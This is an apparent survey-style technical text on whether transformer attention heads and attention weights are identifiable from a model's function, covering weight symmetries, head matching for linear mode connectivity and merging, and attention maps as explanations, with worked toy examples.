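Two models have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that raw weights typically lack this property, but that it often appears once one accounts for symmetries.

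Averaging the weights of two layers that compute the same function can produce a layer that computes a different one. For example, take the two-head toy layer and a copy of it with the heads in the opposite order. At the midpoint, where their weights are averaged, both heads have query and value matrices $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)^\top$, key matrix $(\ln3,0)^\top$ and output block $(2,2)$. On the input $(1,0),(0,1)$, this layer returns $(2,2)$ for both tokens, while the original returns $(2,3)$ and $(1,2)$. If the loss is the squared error against the original's output on this input, it is 0 for both copies and 2 at the midpoint.

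The choice of coordinates within a head causes the same problem. Reversing the signs of head 1's value matrix and output block leaves its OV matrix unchanged. But averaging the original and reversed weights makes the value matrix and output block both zero, so head 1 writes nothing.

### Choosing the order of the heads

In their 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues give a two-stage matching method that needs only the weights and no data. The first stage finds the order of the heads. Let the first model's layer have heads $(A_i,B_i)$ and the second's $(A'_j,B'_j)$. The cost of pairing head $i$ with head $j$ is

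$$C_{ij}=\|A_i-A'_j\|^2+\|B_i-B'_j\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. (Their version omits the factor $1/\sqrt{D_k}$.) Basis changes inside a head cancel in both matrices, so they don't affect the cost. The method then picks the order with the lowest total cost. There are $h!$ possible orders, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only as $h^3$.

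In a small example where tokens are single numbers, each head is a pair of a QK number and an OV number. The first model has heads $(0,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,-2)$, and the second has $(1,-1)$, $(5,1)$ and $(2,1)$.

| Cost | Second model, head 1 | Second model, head 2 | Second model, head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, head 1 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| First model, head 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| First model, head 3 | 1 | 25 | 10 |

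The best assignment pairs heads 1, 2 and 3 of the first model with heads 3, 2 and 1 of the second, for a total of $4+4+1=9$. Keeping the original numbering gives a total of 19. Pairing each head with its nearest partner doesn't work, because heads 1 and 2 of the first model are both closest to head 3 of the second. If head 2 is paired with it, head 1's pairing adds 25, and the total is 27.

Before computing the costs, Tran and colleagues centre each row of a QK matrix by subtracting the row's mean, which preserves the head's function only if all tokens have the same coordinate sum. In this example each row has a single entry, so centring would make every QK number zero. Heads 1 and 2 of the first model would then look identical, and the assignments that cost 9 and 27 would tie. Tran and colleagues use the centred matrices only to compute the costs, so the models' weights don't change and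 the worst outcome is a poor pairing.

In models with RoPE, the cost can also miss differences between heads that appear only when two tokens are some distance apart, because it compares the products $W^QW^{K\top}$ without any rotation. For instance, stretching one coordinate of a rotating pair and shrinking the other in the queries, while applying the inverse scaling to the keys, changes the head but adds nothing to the cost.

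### Aligning coordinates inside each pair

The second stage takes each matched pair of heads and looks for the invertible matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\|W^Q-\overline W^QM\|^2+\|W^K-\overline W^K(M^{-1})^\top\|^2,$$

where the bar marks the second model. It does the same for the values and outputs. If $M$ has to be orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, a singular value decomposition gives the best choice directly. Tran and colleagues start from that solution and then use gradient descent to search among all invertible matrices.

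The extra search matters when two heads split the same product differently between their query and key weights. Suppose one head has query weight 3 and key weight 1, and the other has 1 and 3. Both have the QK number 3, but averaging their weights gives a head with QK number $2\times2=4$. An orthogonal $1\times1$ matrix can only change signs, which doesn't help. Multiplying the second head's query weight by 3 and dividing its key weight by 3 makes the two heads identical.

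With RoPE, matching the queries and keys of two heads involves choosing only an angle and a scaling factor for each coordinate pair. A formula gives the best angle for any given factor, so the search for each pair is only over the factor.

### Tests on partly retrained models

Tran and colleagues produce models to match by replacing part of a trained model with new random weights and retraining only that part. They repeat this with different random seeds and measure performance at 25 evenly spaced points on the line between the weights of two retrained models. In separate experiments, they retrain the first attention layer, all the attention layers, the first attention layer together with its feed-forward network, or the whole model. They use vision transformers (which treat patches of an image as tokens) on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, BERT on text classification,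 and GPT-2 and Llama models on language modelling. The models have up to 12 layers and 16 heads per layer.

Tran and colleagues examined the two stages most closely in six-layer models with four heads per layer, after retraining the first attention layer. Four heads have only 24 possible orders, so they could try all of them, applying the second stage each time. They ranked the orders from lowest loss barrier to highest. Across four datasets and two kinds of positional encoding, the order their method chose had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7, compared with 12.5 for a random choice. The best order improved little on the chosen one, whose barrier was higher by less than 5% of the gap between the best order and plain averaging.

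The table gives results for the models with added position vectors. The barriers are percentages of the barrier for plain averaging.

| Dataset | Average rank of chosen order | Order only | Order and orthogonal alignment | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 78.3 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1 | 74.6 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| IMDB reviews | 4.5 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 10.3 |
| DBPedia | 2.9 | 61.8 | 10.9 | 7.1 |

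Across all settings, the full method cuts barriers to roughly 7–12% of those for plain averaging. Without the second stage, most of the barrier remains even though the heads are in a near-optimal order. The orthogonal step alone reduces it to 10–16%, so most of the improvement comes from aligning coordinates. A poor head order still gives worse results, even after the second stage.

These tests favour the method because both models share all their frozen layers. The retrained heads therefore read from and write to the same coordinate system, and the later layers require roughly the same summed output from them. The only unknowns are the order and bases that the one-layer theorem describes.

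When the whole model was retrained, Tran and colleagues found linear mode connectivity only on small datasets. They didn't find it on ImageNet, WikiText-103, Enwik8 or One Billion Word, even after extensive searches over head orders and random seeds. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex as datasets and models grow. They also conclude that connectivity appears consistently in encoder-only models but may fail in decoder-only language models. This doesn't fit their own results, since the vision transformers that lacked connectivity on ImageNet are encoder-only.

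A simpler possibility is that the method lacks a step it needs. For whole models, Tran and colleagues add a step that matches the neurons in the feed-forward networks, but none that rotates the space through which the layers pass information.

### Rotating the residual stream

In most transformers, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers read from that sum. RMSNorm only rescales a vector's length, so it makes no difference whether we apply an orthogonal matrix $G$ before it or after it. We can therefore replace every vector $x$ in the stream by $xG$, provided that every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes $G$ and every matrix that writes to it applies $G$. Once the learned gains are part of the neighbouring weights, the model computes the same function as before, but every head in every layer has changed:

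$$A_i\to G^\top A_iG,\qquad B_i\to G^\top B_iG .$$

The function a whole model computes does not uniquely determine even the QK and OV matrices. The one-layer theorem fixes them only relative to the coordinates of the layer's input, and in a deep model those coordinates are partly arbitrary. Rotating the coordinates changes the matrices but not the attention weights on a given text, because the rotation cancels in every score.

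Ignoring the rotation can produce a wrong match. Let $G$ swap the two coordinates of the toy layer. Compare the original heads with their own rotated copies:

| Cost | Copy of head 1 | Copy of head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| Head 2 | 2.4 | 34.4 |

The assignment with the smallest total mismatch pairs each head with the other head's copy. If we undo the rotation first, each head matches its own copy with zero mismatch.

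*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* therefore starts by estimating one rotation for the whole model. It stacks each model's weights along the residual stream into a matrix, $R$ for one model and $R'$ for the other, and again uses a singular value decomposition to find the orthogonal matrix $G$ that minimises $\|R-R'G\|^2$. It then matches heads by comparing their QK and OV matrices, and permutes the feed-forward neurons. These steps use only the weights. An optional last step, learned matching, averages the two models in roughly equal proportions and adjusts the rotation and permutations by gradient descent to reduce the averaged model's loss on training data.

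The paper tests this on small six-layer models trained from scratch with different seeds. Each layer has eight heads.

| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
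| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With permutations only, learned matching does about as well as matching by weights, so most of the improvement from learning comes from the rotation. The remaining barrier for GPT-2 is not negligible, because a loss increase of 0.41 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about a third.

The head order from weight matching barely changed during learned matching. This could mean that weight matching had already found the right pairs, or that gradient descent is bad at changing a discrete choice. Li and Shen (2026) give some support to the second explanation in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, where they keep the permutations from weight matching fixed because they found permutations inefficient and hard to optimise in large models.

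Tran and colleagues object that the earlier method compares the products $W^QW^{K\top}$ and $W^VW^O$ but doesn't align the bases of the factors. This matters when averaging heads, because averaging the products instead usually gives a matrix whose rank is too high to fit in one head. They also point out that models with LayerNorm must be rewritten in RMSNorm form before the rotation applies. The rewriting doesn't change the function either trained model computes, but it does change the intermediate models on the straight line between them.

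Li and Shen combine the rotation with basis changes inside the heads, and they transform both models instead of fitting one to the other. They report barriers close to zero on WikiText between language models with 160 million parameters. Large vision transformers stay above 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line, and language models with billions of parameters show only small barriers. These results are evidence against the idea that scale alone rules out linear mode connectivity, although Li and Shen use data to learn the alignment and Tran and colleagues do not.

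A low barrier after learned matching is evidence about the two models, because every allowed move leaves both of their functions unchanged. It is weaker evidence about individual heads. For a stream of width 512, the rotation alone has 130,816 adjustable numbers, and the optimisation lowers the loss of the averaged model as a whole, so some heads could be poorly matched while the rest of the model compensates.

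### Merging fine-tuned models

Model fusion combines several trained models into one by averaging their weights, so that a user has to run only a single model. The distance between the models affects how well this works. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, reduce the distance by rotating the queries and keys of each head together, and likewise the values and outputs. They derive the best rotation from the singular value decomposition of

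$$W^{Q\top}\overline W^Q+W^{K\top}\overline W^K,$$

plus similar terms for the biases. This is the orthogonal part of the second stage in the method of Tran and colleagues, and it takes less than four seconds per pair of models.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models related to BERT, on several datasets for emotion classification and for finding names in text, then merged the resulting models. Their claim of consistent improvement is too strong. With plain averaging, RoBERTa's scores didn't change on either task (35.87 and 60.88). DeBERTa's emotion score also stayed the same, at 2.99, but its score for finding names rose from 27.54 to 31.31, and from 10.80 to 23.30 on a dataset from outside the training collection.

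Models fine-tuned from the same starting point often have little to align, because their heads normally keep their order and stay close to their original bases. This is also why the method can omit a step for reordering heads. Omitting it is a more serious problem for models trained separately. In a test on two vision transformers, matching raised the accuracy of the plain average on CIFAR-10 from 7.60% to 10.22%, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Combined with a stronger merging method, matching raised accuracy from 32.08% to 32.50%.

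Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a single scaling factor to each rotation. This made almost no difference, whereas Tran and colleagues got clearly lower barriers by searching all invertible matrices. The two results are compatible because a single factor can't correct a head whose coordinates need different amounts of stretching.

### Networks that read other networks' weights

Tran and colleagues first used the symmetry group in Transformer-NFN, their 2024 neural functional network (NFN) that takes a transformer's weights as input. They built the symmetries into its layers. They also released more than 125,000 sets of weights for training and testing it, taken from small transformers trained either to recognise handwritten digits or to sort news articles by topic. Transformer-NFN was more accurate than the other methods they tried at predicting how well these transformers perform on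 new data.

This approach needs no matching, since the network gives the same prediction for every version of a layer that the group connects. Matching is useful when we want a correspondence between heads, for example to average two models. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes recent methods that train a network to produce the alignment map, so we don't have to solve a new assignment problem for each pair of models.

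Sarangi and colleagues avoid weights altogether by running each model on a set of learned inputs and training a predictor on the outputs. Their version, HiddenProbe, also reads the outputs of the intermediate layers, and it gave the best results on several benchmarks, including some with transformers. The order of the heads and the bases inside them don't affect any of these outputs. However, rotating the residual stream changes the intermediate vectors but not the final outputs, so using the intermediate vectors reintroduces an ambiguity.

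### From one layer to a stack

A proof for one layer doesn't carry over to a deep network, even if we apply it to each layer in turn. The proof assumes that the observer can choose the layer's input and see its output, but someone who sees only the whole network's inputs and outputs can't do either for a middle layer.

Consider two layers with one head each and no residual connections. The first layer's OV matrix $B_1$ affects the scores in the second layer, which depend on the original tokens through

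$$B_1A_2B_1^\top .$$

For any invertible $D\times D$ matrix $C$, we can replace $B_1$ by $B_1C$, $A_2$ by $C^{-1}A_2(C^{-1})^\top$ and $B_2$ by $C^{-1}B_2$ without changing the function the stack computes. The function therefore determines at most $A_1$, $B_1A_2B_1^\top$ and $B_1B_2$. A residual connection with RMSNorm leaves less freedom, because all the layers share one stream and $C$ has to be the same rotation in every layer.

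A layer can also prevent the heads in later layers from being uniquely determined. If $A_1=0$, the first layer averages its inputs uniformly and outputs the same vector for every token. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the second layer's QK matrix can take any value without changing the output.

For stacks of single-head layers without softmax, Henry and colleagues proved that generic weights have only three kinds of symmetry: changing bases between queries and keys, changing bases between layers, and rescaling the layers against each other. The rescaling compounds with depth because each layer is cubic in its input. In a two-layer stack, doubling the first layer's QK matrix multiplies the final output by 8, and dividing the product of the OV matrices by 8 restores it.

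They conjectured that softmax removes the rescaling and adds no new symmetry. To test this, they counted the independent directions that change the function in two-layer softmax stacks at eight widths, and the count agreed with the conjecture each time. This kind of test covers only the neighbourhood of one set of weights, so it can't detect another, distant set with the same function.

At ICML 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. In October, Konda settled it for single-head stacks without masks or residual connections. The proof uses nearly equal tokens, such as $m+\varepsilon z$ and $m-\varepsilon z$ with small $\varepsilon$. The first layer moves their average by order $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks their difference to order $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer receives this smaller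 difference, so it moves the average by order $\varepsilon^6$, and the third by order $\varepsilon^{18}$. Because each layer's contribution has a different power of $\varepsilon$, one can find the first QK matrix, subtract everything the first layer contributes, and then find the second from what remains.

The same powers show how small the later layers' contributions can be. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first three layers contribute on the order of $10^{-2}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-18}$, and the last of these is lost in double precision when added to a number of ordinary size. In one of Konda's experiments, where only a single weight in the last layer was unknown, the typical error in that weight rose from 0.5% to 131% when the noise in the output rose from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$. These figures are for inputs and weights that lead attention to make the tokens nearly identical, an effect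 that residual connections can counteract. Nobody has measured how common such weak sensitivity is in trained models.

Identifiability remains an open question for stacks with several softmax heads per layer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* expects these stacks to behave like ordinary networks, with each head acting as a neuron that outputs a sequence of vectors. It also explains that if a model's heads are identifiable and mirroring the input image only mirrors the output, then each head must either respond symmetrically or swap roles with another head. In a small image model with eight heads, trained to reproduce its input, mirroring the image approximately mirrored the attention patterns of six heads, while the other two exchanged patterns.

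Residual connections create further exceptions. If one of two consecutive attention layers adds nothing to the residual stream, the other can occupy either position without changing the function, so its heads don't belong to a definite layer. Such weights are special cases. Henry and colleagues believe that generic weights in stacks with residual connections are still unique up to the known changes, but they haven't proved it.

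Nobody has shown that the known symmetries of a complete transformer are the only ones. Reordering heads and neurons, changing bases inside heads and rotating the residual stream all preserve the function, but other changes that involve several layers at once may preserve it too. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their negative results. If a search finds no low-loss line between two large models, the models may have different heads, or the search may have left out a symmetry that would have aligned them.

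## What a single output reveals about heads and attention weights

Several researchers report that attention heads, or the weights they give to tokens, are not identifiable. These researchers consider only the output on a single input, so their findings don't contradict the uniqueness results.

### Splitting the sum of the heads

Giansalvo Cirrincione's theorem on head-channel non-identifiability, from *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (April 2026), rules out recovering one head's contribution linearly from the sum. Cirrincione also counts the missing information. Suppose there are $n$ tokens and $H$ heads, and each head produces $d_k$ numbers per token before the output projection. To isolate one head by subtraction, an observer needs the outputs of the other $H-1$ heads, which come to

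$$n(H-1)d_k$$

numbers. BERT-base has 12 heads of size 64, so for 512 tokens this is $512\times11\times64=360{,}448$, or 704 per token.

But an observer who knows the output projection may not need any of these numbers. In the two-head toy layer, head 1 has the output block $(0,4)$ and head 2 has $(4,0)$, so this observer can split the output $(2,3)$ into $(0,3)$ from head 1 and $(2,0)$ from head 2. In BERT-base, the output blocks form a 768-by-768 matrix, which is generically invertible. Subtracting the output bias from a token's output and multiplying by the inverse gives all 768 numbers that the heads produced, the first 64 from head 1, the next 64 from head 2, and so on. This map is linear, so the theorem fails for such an observer.

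In this case the map from head outputs to their sum is invertible, and the order of the blocks in the matrix shows which component came from which head. Cirrincione concedes the invertibility but argues that one still can't match components to heads. The published proof also has a gap, because it needs the head's output block to send two different head outputs to the same vector, which a block of rank $d_k$ never does.

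The theorem does hold for someone who sees the sum without knowing the output projection. Cirrincione changes bases between value matrices and output blocks, and finds that the layer's output stays the same up to rounding error. This numerical check doesn't test that claim, because the changes also preserve each head's contribution. The output would stay the same whether or not the contributions were recoverable.

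Even when the projection is known, a layer's output does not always determine the outputs of its heads. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 32 heads of size 128, for a combined width of 4,096. The models' parameter counts imply token vectors of length 2,048. In such a layer, the heads' combined outputs for each token can change in at least 2,048 independent directions without changing their projected sum.

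### What later layers can read

An analyst who has the model doesn't face this problem, but must separate the heads before their outputs are summed, because each coordinate of the layer's output can combine contributions from all of them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes existing code that tried to remove a head by zeroing a head-sized slice of the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, the effects of zeroing these slices had almost no correlation ($r=0.057$) with the effects of removing the same heads before the projection.

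Later layers receive only the sum of the head outputs and the token's own vector, which the residual connection adds. In the toy layer, this sum is $(1,0)+(2,3)=(3,3)$ for token 1 and $(0,1)+(1,2)=(1,3)$ for token 2. Head 1 writes only to the second coordinate, adding 3 for token 1 and 2 for token 2. The second coordinate of the sum is 3 for both tokens, so a later head that reads only that coordinate can't distinguish the two contributions.

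However, a later head can use an earlier one without recovering its contribution exactly. Training adjusts both heads' weights together, so the earlier head can write in directions that few other components use, and the later head can read mainly from those directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found low-rank channels of this kind between layers and could predict known interactions between heads from the weights alone. These channels have limited capacity, so the model has trouble copying the right item when one channel carries many items from the context.

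Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how strongly pairs of heads are coupled in seven models. If $W$ is the matrix through which one head writes and $R$ the matrix through which a later head reads, the coupling is

$$C=\frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For randomly oriented heads and token vectors of length $d$, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs were far from this chance level, with some strongly coupled and others avoiding each other. The weights show only which channels exist, not how much a particular text uses them. Still, they suggest that later layers can partly distinguish particular heads, which an impossibility result about exact recovery doesn't rule out.

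### Would a gate on each head help?

As a partial remedy, Cirrincione proposes a position-gated output projection. It multiplies each head's contribution at position $i$ by a number between 0 and 1,

$$g_h(x_i,i)=\sigma\big(x_iw_h+p_iu_h+b_h\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the token's vector, $p_i$ encodes its position, and $w_h$, $u_h$ and $b_h$ are learned. For BERT-base, Cirrincione puts the cost at less than 1.6% of the output projection's weights. The formula actually requires $12\times(768+768+1)=18{,}444$ new parameters, or about 3.1%. The lower figure is right only without the position term.

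It's hard to see how the gate would make heads recoverable. The layer still outputs a sum, and the gates are additional unknowns for an observer who sees only that sum. The gate also doesn't remove the symmetry between heads, since swapping two heads along with their gates leaves the layer's function unchanged.

Cirrincione leaves testing the gate in a trained model for later work, but predicts that in a fine-tuned BERT, the gates of heads with more asymmetric QK matrices will depend more on position, with a correlation above 0.6.

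The closest existing test is by Qiu and colleagues, who gave each head a gate that depends on the token's vector but has no separate position term. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gates added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.792. They attribute the benefit of gating to added non-linearity and to gates that are often close to zero. When all heads shared the same gate values, perplexity was 5.801, although the gains on most of the other benchmarks were smaller. Since a shared gate does not distinguish the heads, most of the improvement in perplexity probably does not come from telling them apart.

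### Many attention patterns with the same output

A similar ambiguity exists inside a single head. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a head's output on one input generally does not determine its attention weights when the sequence is longer than the head's value dimension, even if we know the value vectors it averages.

Let $a$ be the row of weights that one token gives to $L$ tokens, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors. The head's output is $aT$, so adding a row $e$ to $a$ leaves the output unchanged if $eT=0$. The rank of $T$ is at most the value dimension $d_v$, so such rows form a space of dimension at least $L-d_v$. The new weights must also sum to one, so the entries of $e$ must sum to zero, which removes at most one more dimension. Softmax weights are positive, and they remain positive after a small enough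 change. The weights can therefore vary in at least $L-d_v-1$ independent directions without changing the output, which is 447 directions for a BERT-base head ($d_v=64$) with 512 tokens.

With four tokens and a value dimension of two, there is one free direction. Suppose the value vectors are the corners of a square:

| Token | Value vector | Pattern A | Pattern B | Even pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
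| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Head output | | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The free direction is $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Pattern A puts more weight on tokens 1 and 4, and pattern B puts more on tokens 2 and 3, but the two cannot be told apart from the head's output alone.

### Could the head have produced the other patterns?

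In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that this argument lets the weights vary freely, whereas a real head computes them from queries and keys. With keys of size $d_k$, the score matrix has rank at most $d_k$, so a head can produce an alternative set of weights only if some score matrix of rank at most $d_k$ gives those weights.

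To test how much this matters, they trained a small classifier on film reviews and used reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives to a head's attention weights that preserved its output. Every alternative required scores of rank above 64. The head could not have produced any of them, because its key size was 64 and the rank of its scores cannot exceed that.

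This rules out most alternatives, but it doesn't show that the original weights are unique. Matrices of rank 64 have measure zero among matrices of this size, so a random search would miss suitable alternatives even if there were many. Patterns A and B are a counterexample to uniqueness with keys of size one. Suppose all four tokens have the query 1, and their keys are $\ln4,0,0,\ln4$. Every token then attends with pattern A. Changing the keys to $0,\ln4,\ln4,0$ gives pattern B for every token, and the score matrix has rank one in both cases. If the token vectors are linearly independent, there are weight matrices that produce these queries, keys and value vectors.

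Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that attention weights can still be non-unique, and suggest two changes to the architecture. One is to shrink the keys, which limits the alternative weights without always eliminating them. The other is to give each head's value vectors the same dimension as the token vectors, 512 in their case, so that the value vectors can be linearly independent even for long inputs. In a trained model, they stayed linearly independent for inputs of up to about 380 tokens.

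They compared the designs on ten text classification datasets. On the film reviews, with keys of size 64, accuracy was 80.3% for the standard design and 87.7% with longer value vectors. With keys of size one, it was 88.4% and 88.8%, respectively. Unique weights therefore don't have to reduce accuracy in small classifiers, although the longer value vectors also add parameters. We can infer little about large language models from these experiments, and redesigning a head doesn't make the attention maps of existing models more informative.

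### Attention maps as explanations

People often use attention weights to show which words a model relied on. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that the weights often fail to explain predictions, partly because very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention can provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts the latter view and tests its attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

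The dispute combines two kinds of non-uniqueness. In the first, two patterns, such as A and B, give exactly the same head output, so no later computation can depend on which one was used. In the second, two patterns give different head outputs but lead to the same prediction, for example when any one of several passages is enough to show that a review is favourable. The second kind depends on the task and the rest of the model, so analysing a single head cannot rule it out.

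Brunner and colleagues introduced effective attention to deal with exact non-uniqueness. It removes the part of the weights that $T$ sends to zero. In BERT's middle layers, the ordinary weights peak on the token that separates sentences, and this peak disappears in the effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on five language tasks. On one of them, the estimated share of maps dominated by vertical stripes, where most tokens attend to the same few tokens, fell from 27.9% to 5.1%. The separator and punctuation lost importance, but the special token at the start of the input did not. They note that Goro Kobayashi and others measured the length of each token's weighted value vector instead, and found that the starting token also contributed little.

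Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so Naim and Asher (2024) proposed efficient attention in *On explaining with attention matrices*. It removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the weights' sum. The resulting weights can still be negative, contrary to their claim that the result is always a probability distribution. For example, with the square's value vectors, the weights $(0.97,0.01,0.01,0.01)$ become $(0.73,0.25,0.25,-0.23)$.

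Both methods give a single answer for patterns A and B, but not the same one:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Effective attention after adding (1, 1) to every value vector | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Efficient attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows that effective attention changes when we shift a value bias and adjust the output bias to compensate, even though the layer's function stays the same. Efficient attention doesn't have this problem. But both methods use a convention to pick one of the many patterns that fit the output, and it need not be the pattern that the head used.

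Naim and Asher argue that efficient attention makes attention weights usable as explanations, because different efficient weights lead to different predictions. Their evidence comes from small classifiers with a single attention layer, not from transformers. They change the efficient weights by replacing each weight $a$ with $1-a$, so for a text of 100 tokens, the new weights sum to 99 instead of 1. This change is so extreme that its effect on the prediction is little evidence about the differences between attention patterns that softmax can produce.

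In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried a gentler intervention in language models. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which increased average attention to these tokens by 16–24%. Prediction didn't improve in GPT-2 or a Llama model with one billion parameters, and there were signs that it got worse in a larger one. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions away. The experiment is a reason to doubt that average attention measures a token's importance, but it doesn't show that the weights of particular heads are irrelevant.

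Anyone who has the model can tell exactly which weights a head used. An attention map accurately shows how the head averaged its value vectors, but not how much each token contributed, because that also depends on the value vectors themselves. In pattern A, for example, token 1 has a weight of 0.4 but adds nothing to the output.

### From one input to all inputs

Patterns A and B come from different QK matrices, and we can tell them apart by changing the input. If we remove token 4 and keep the same queries and keys, the weights on the other three tokens are in the ratio 4:1:1 for the first head and 1:4:4 for the second. The outputs are then $(0.17,0.17)$ and $(0.44,0.44)$. With three tokens and a value dimension of two, the weights here can't change without changing the output.

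In a bare layer with one head, outputs on one- and two-token inputs are enough to recover the head, unless its OV matrix is zero. The recovered QK matrix then determines the attention weights on every longer input, including a 512-token text whose output alone would leave the weights free to vary in hundreds of directions.

Similarly, the toy layer's output for one token does not determine what each head contributed to the sum. The split $(1,1)+(1,2)$ fits that output, but so do others. However, by the head independence theorem of Tran and colleagues, any layer that matches the toy layer on every input has the same canonical heads.

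## Judging whether an identified head is a meaningful unit

The "unique role" that Tran and colleagues attribute to each head need not be understandable. An untrained layer with random weights almost surely satisfies the conditions of their theorem, even though none of its heads does anything useful. Whether a trained head has one understandable job depends on what training produced.

### What uniqueness supports

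In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They analysed each head through the two products that correspond to $A_i$ and $B_i$, because which tokens a head reads from is separate from what information it moves. Many later papers adopted this approach.

Let $E$ be the model's embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, and let $U$ be the matrix that turns a final vector into scores for the next token. Then $EA_iE^\top$ contains each token's attention score for every other token, and $EB_iU$ shows how attending to a token changes the prediction. In a one-layer model, each head is a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which the current token B attends back to A, which makes C more likely to come next.

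The uniqueness result justifies working with the products, since the separate query and key matrices depend on a choice of coordinates inside the head. The token tables are even more stable, because they stay the same when rotating the residual stream changes $A_i$ and $B_i$.

The theorem also justifies treating the heads' contributions as separate terms. Elhage and colleagues call heads independent because they run in parallel and none uses another's output, which is true of any attention layer, even one with duplicate heads. The theorem further shows that, for canonical heads, the terms don't depend on how the weights are stored. However, the heads' effects on the model's final prediction need not add up, because later layers process the sum nonlinearly.

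### Parts that share one attention pattern

The uniqueness of heads does not extend to parts of a head, because a head can be split in infinitely many ways. Any choice of $B'$ and $B''$ with $B_i=B'+B''$ gives two parts that use the same attention weights and add up to the original head.

Suppose a head has the identity as its OV matrix and attends fully to a token with the vector $(3,1)$. We could describe the head as copying the two coordinates separately, which gives $(3,0)+(0,1)$, or as copying their average and half their difference, which gives $(2,2)+(1,-1)$. If the first coordinate stands for "plural" and the second for "past tense", the first description seems more natural, but only because we know how the rest of the model uses the coordinates. The layer's function alone doesn't determine which description to choose. A singular value decomposition would usually pick one split by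 convention, but it doesn't determine one here because the singular values are equal.

The QK matrix splits differently because softmax exponentiates the attention scores. We can explain a score as a sum of parts, but exponentiating turns that sum into a product. For example, if two parts each add $\ln3$ to a token's score, together they multiply its weight relative to the other tokens by nine. The parts of a QK matrix therefore act together on one attention pattern, and we can't treat them as separate heads whose outputs add up.

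*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this additivity of scores by writing the vectors at two tokens as sums of features, which are directions that a separately trained network has learned to associate with recognisable content. The score is then a sum over pairs of features. Given a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". In the heads responsible, a feature for "Mary" matches one for "token after Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles independently matches another feature for such names. The method explains scores, but it doesn't automatically show which tokens reduced the attention weights of others by competing with them.

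### One job that needs two heads

A single job can also be spread across more than one head. Take four tokens S, N, P and Q with linearly independent vectors $s,n,p,q$, and two vectors $c$ and $d$ that point in different directions. We want the layer to write $c$ at P and $d$ at Q if S came earlier, and nothing otherwise.

No single head can do this. On the one-token sequence P, its attention weight is 1, so $pB$ must be zero, and $qB$ must be zero for the same reason. On the sequences S P and S Q, the head can then write only multiples of $sB$, so it can't write $c$ in one case and $d$ in the other.

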